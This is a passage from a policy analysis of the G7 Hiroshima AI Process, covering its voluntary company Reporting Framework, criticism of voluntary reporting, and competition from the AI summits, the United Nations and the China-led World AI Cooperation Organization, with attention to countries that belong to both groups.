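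A law, strategy or official guideline that cited the Code of Conduct would be stronger evidence of adoption. The Action Plan does not mention one in Singapore, South Korea, Viet Nam, India, Australia or Kenya, but it lists projects rather than national rules, so it cannot show whether any of these countries has drawn on the Code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the EU adopting the OECD's definition of an AI system in its AI Act, but this is evidence of borrowing from an OECD text, not from the Code. Similar wording would not prove the Code's influence either, because many AI frameworks cover testing, security and transparency.

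### Arguments over voluntary reporting

In a statement to the G7 in June 2025, CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, called the first company reports a meaningful step towards accountability but argued that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". They asked the G7 countries to turn the principles into enforceable law, ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and ban AI uses that violate human rights. The OECD's handling of reports supports their main point, because nobody has checked what a company wrote and its report gives no legal claim to someone harmed by an AI system.

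Bogen and colleagues accept that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management. Their case for the framework is that it lets companies learn from each other's practices, business customers compare suppliers, and researchers see where practice is converging. However, the first reports were hard to compare, which weakens all three benefits. Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. Yet if outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company gains little by reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest that Friends Group governments could change this by giving credit for good reports when they buy AI systems or award funding, which they can do without a new law.

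Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all reported under the framework, donate to Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, a co-author of the study, had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. The study discloses both facts. It also criticises how little large developers revealed, so it does not appear to favour them.

Publishing a report may also benefit a company legally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a published report gives a court a record of the care an organisation took. The same report could equally help a claimant if the company had not done what it reported. Either use requires a report specific enough to test, and most of the first reports were not specific enough.

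In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has also advised the Japanese government, argues that summit declarations rarely produce lasting cooperation on their own, and that in the Hiroshima process consultations, meetings and questionnaires built it gradually. The best evidence for this is the framework's revision. Companies reported, the OECD studied the reports and took in comments, and version 2.0 addressed several of the complaints. Takemi also believes that the process has helped participants develop "comparable practices", but this is hard to reconcile with what Bogen and colleagues found in the first reports. Most of the organisations involved in the reporting and revision were from G7 countries, so the revision is weaker evidence of cooperation with the rest of the Friends Group.

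Version 2.0 should make reports easier to compare, but *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version still does not ask companies which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete a report without naming any of its own risks. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also found that 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies did not acknowledge a single AI risk in the public documents that the researchers examined.

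Saeri and colleagues see climate reporting as a model. It began as scattered voluntary disclosure, moved to a common format and then became compulsory in some countries. They cite research on the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers once they had to report them. This suggests that CAIDP is right about the value of legal duties, but also that voluntary reports can help prepare for such duties by giving regulators a shared vocabulary and a record of what companies do. Regulators in Kenya or Indonesia do not yet have such a record for their own companies, which could not report under the framework's original rules.

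## Competition from the AI summits, the United Nations and a China-led organisation

Kenya and Indonesia, both members of the Friends Group, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body led by China. Their companies could not use the Reporting Framework under its original rules. Governments that want to discuss AI rules or get help with AI can now turn to the Friends Group, WAICO, the AI summit series or the United Nations. Because governments can take part in all four, the forums compete more for ministers' time and for influence over national policy than for members.

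| Forum | Who belongs | Who attends | What it produces | References to the Hiroshima AI Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | 70 countries and regions in August 2026 | Mostly officials; nine of 34 delegations at ministerial level in March 2026 | A one-year plan of voluntary projects | Supports the process by definition |
| AI summit series | Governments the host invites | Leaders and ministers | Declarations | The Seoul and Paris declarations name it |
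| United Nations | All 193 member states | Diplomats, ministers and leaders | Resolutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue between governments | None in Japan's summary of the UN's work on AI |
| WAICO | 38 founding members in November 2026 | Deputy prime ministers, ministers and ambassadors at the signings | A founding agreement, with practical cooperation planned | None in China's summary of the agreement |

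### A stage at the AI summits

The summit series began at Bletchley in the United Kingdom, six months before the Friends Group, and attracts presidents and prime ministers. Its declarations have given the process some recognition. In the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU acknowledged the Friends Group by name, less than three weeks after its launch. But all 11 were founding members of the group, so they were largely acknowledging their own work.

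The Paris statement of February 2025 had a wider range of supporters, including China among about 60 governments and international bodies that signed it. It lists the Hiroshima AI Process among existing AI initiatives. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had helped write the Code of Conduct as G7 members, did not sign. The listing is also weak support, because it comes with no request that signatories use the Code.

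Japan and the OECD have mainly used the summits to reach the people already attending them. The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. At the Delhi summit a year later, the OECD and its partners held a 55-minute session in a side room on how company reports and joint work on testing could complement national policy. Prime Minister Takaichi also used the summit to publicise the Friends Group's March meeting.

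The summits' official titles changed from safety in 2023 to action in 2025 and impact in 2026. Each host can choose a new theme, which the Hiroshima texts may not fit. The Friends Group has kept the same texts since its launch, which is useful to regulators who need a stable reference, but it has never drawn leaders the way the summits do.

### Wider support at the United Nations

The UN's texts on AI have much broader support than the Hiroshima AI Process. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus in 2024. The United States led the first, on AI for sustainable development, which had 123 co-sponsors in March. China led the second, on helping countries build AI capacity, which had 145 in July. These counts come from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which lists the G7 countries and China among the co-sponsors of both.

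The first resolution shares the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" with the Hiroshima AI Process. This is poor evidence that the process influenced it, because President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the same phrase in its title and the United States led the resolution. Japan's foreign ministry does not claim any such influence, although it describes the UN texts and the process on the same web page.

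In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on the terms for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments met for the Dialogue in July 2026. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. The UN can bring both countries into the same discussion, which the Friends Group cannot do while China stays outside it.

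Developers of advanced AI have also taken their concerns to the UN. In September 2026 France convened a Security Council session where the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for international cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the new scientific panel, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", as Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had joined the launch of the Friends Group by video link in 2024, spoke in person to the council, which can issue binding decisions.

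But the UN is unlikely to produce binding rules on AI soon. The day before the session, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Earlier that month, G20 innovation ministers meeting in North Carolina had asked countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). This opposition to regulation makes a voluntary code easier to defend than a treaty, which helps the Hiroshima AI Process survive but does not ensure that anyone uses it.

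At the UN, China and Zambia lead a group of friends on AI capacity-building, which is separate from Japan's Friends Group despite the similar name. Neither country was on the Friends Group's October 2025 list, and both signed the WAICO agreement.

### China's new organisation

China proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among them. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names 28 of the signatories, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names the other, Pakistan. The signatories include Russia, Brazil and South Africa but no OECD or EU country.

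Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a foreign ministry briefing quoted by the blogger Mchunu (*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The ministry's spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratification, which suggests that most other founders had yet to ratify.

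China gave the launch far more political weight than Japan has given the Friends Group. Deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed in person, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. President Xi Jinping spoke at the accompanying conference the next day. When the Friends Group met in Tokyo in March, a state minister read out a message from Takaichi. But not every government treated WAICO as a priority. Viet Nam signed two weeks after the ceremony, through its chargé d'affaires in China.

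The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, a more substantial legal step than supporting the "spirit" of a G7 process. It is less clear what WAICO will ask of AI developers. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the UN Charter and beneficial, safe and fair AI, but describes nothing like the Code of Conduct's instructions on testing and public reports. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), the Shanghai conference also produced action plans on AI cooperation and ethical governance, but these were conference documents, not rules of the new body.

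China's practical offers were more concrete and included 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in South-East Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab states, and wider access to Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning platform that uses AI. Japan offers similar help, including training and support for local-language models. The two countries therefore compete most directly in providing assistance, where the wording of the Code hardly matters.

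The founders had different reasons to sign. Angga Raka Prabowo, Indonesia's deputy minister for communications and digital affairs, said WAICO was "not merely a consultative forum" and linked it to fairer technology transfer. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped to promote Russian AI abroad. According to Starr, only four of the original signatories (China, Malaysia, Brazil and Russia) are in the top 30 of the Global AI Index, a ranking of national AI capacity by the British company Tortoise Media. Most of the others are more likely to use AI built elsewhere than to develop advanced models, so they are more interested in training and technology than in a code for developers.

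### Countries that belong to both

At least eight members of the Friends Group have signed the WAICO agreement. Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia and Serbia signed at the July ceremony, and Brunei and Viet Nam followed two weeks later. All eight are on the October 2025 list of Friends Group members from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Kazakhstan is apparently a ninth. The number may be higher, because most of the group's later members are unidentified.

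These eight countries are a small part of a group of 70, but they account for much of its reach beyond Japan's established partners. They make up more than half of the 15 countries on the October list from outside the OECD and the EU. The other seven are Argentina, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is among the 37 WAICO signatories that can be named.

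The overlap is greatest in South-East Asia, where six of the eight countries on the October list signed. The other two, Singapore and Thailand, are the only governments in the region that lead projects under the Friends Group's Action Plan. The most active members may have seen less need for a Chinese alternative, but two countries are too few to establish a pattern. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and semiconductor supply chains, and that membership may have influenced its decision more.

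Of the eight countries besides Japan represented by ministers at the Tokyo meeting in March, four (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia) signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai four months later. Cambodia had signed a memorandum with Japan in January, and its minister discussed digital cooperation with his Japanese counterpart during the Tokyo meeting, according to Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications. Brazil, the meeting's only observer, also signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

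Central Asia followed a similar course. All the region's countries except Turkmenistan signed the agreement in Shanghai, seven months after they launched their AI partnership with Japan. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, and it invited Japan to an AI forum in Astana in October 2026, according to DKNews' *Japan noted Kazakhstan’s strong potential in the field of AI*. Kazakhstan seems to want to work with several partners rather than choose between them.

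Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed for Indonesia, defended this approach by saying that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different orientations and priorities. He was not discussing the Friends Group, but his argument applies to it even more easily, since supporting voluntary principles does not stop a country from accepting Chinese training. The G7 countries themselves co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024.

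The Friends Group gained four members between March and August 2026, and no government is known to have left, so dual membership is not evidence that countries have abandoned the process. But joining does not necessarily mean siding with the G7 on AI governance, since at least eight member governments also helped to found an organisation that China presents as its answer to "the call of the Global South". Dual membership also does not show whose guidance these governments will follow when they write their own rules.

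### The process on the G7's agenda since 2025

The Hiroshima AI Process also had to compete for attention within the G7. In 2023 the leaders issued a statement devoted to it. Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, concentrated on getting businesses to use AI. At their June summit in Kananaskis, the leaders issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity" and launched an AI Adoption Roadmap. According to the chronology compiled by CAIDP, they planned in the roadmap's annex to "leverage the outcomes" of the process to build trust.

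In Montréal that December, G7 ministers still noted "interest in [the Reporting Framework's] continued uptake" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The statement was lukewarm, but it led to some practical work on a weakness that readers of the first reports had noticed.

France gave the process more support in 2026. In their May declaration, the digital ministers recognised it as an important platform for governments, companies and other groups, and welcomed the Friends Group's Action Plan. The ministers met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, describes the statement in detail.

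The October statement covers cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also discusses how developers could identify and reduce risks before and after releasing a model. These subjects are close to the first action in the Code of Conduct, so after a year devoted to adoption, the G7 had returned to something like the original purpose of the process.

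The ministers described the Hiroshima AI Process and their May declaration as the basis for this work. They listed the Reporting Framework among the existing efforts they could use, along with an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the main standards bodies. They also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response if a serious problem developed quickly, but did not decide to create one.

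The security discussion was limited to the G7 and the OECD, so the Friends Group was not represented. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, four of which are Friends Group members, joined the same meeting only for an item on protecting young people online. G7 ministers may have wanted a small group for sensitive security matters, but the arrangement shows that membership gives a country little access to the G7's own decisions on advanced AI.

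### Eclipsed, or doing a different job?

Analysts cited by TNW describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, including the G7 process. An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia through training and other help, and that it presented itself as a voice for countries left behind in AI. Angga made a similar point when he contrasted WAICO with a consultative forum, although he did not name the Friends Group. If developing countries mainly want technology and skills, the Friends Group, which meets to exchange views, has less to offer them than WAICO, which is backed by China's money and AI industry.

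Much of this case still rests on promises, because WAICO was only months old in November 2026 and China was still working to get it running. Japan and the World Bank had also offered training through the Friends Group, so the difference is partly that China's launch was larger and drew more political attention than anything Japan had organised for the group.

Fujii Hisayuki, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, took the opposite view at the October G7 meeting. He called the Hiroshima AI Process a common foundation for international AI governance and said it had to respond quickly to new risks. He presented the Friends Group as a way to share the G7's values globally, alongside separate cooperation with the G7 and the OECD on risk assessment. On this account, the G7 itself deals with the most dangerous systems.

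This division of labour has some support. The Code of Conduct addresses developers directly, which the two UN resolutions and the WAICO agreement were not written to do. 春夏冬 also argues that Japan benefits when the G7 builds on existing work, because Japan can bring a framework it already runs instead of fighting over the design of a new institution.

But the same article warns that adding members to the Friends Group will not by itself produce more reporting. Fujii's description also fits the G7 better than it fits the countries meant to receive the G7's values, several of which have now helped found a rival body. WAICO could replace much of what the Friends Group offers a government seeking training or computing resources. A regulator looking for a text on how developers should test and report on advanced models has less reason to turn to WAICO, at least until it publishes its own rules.
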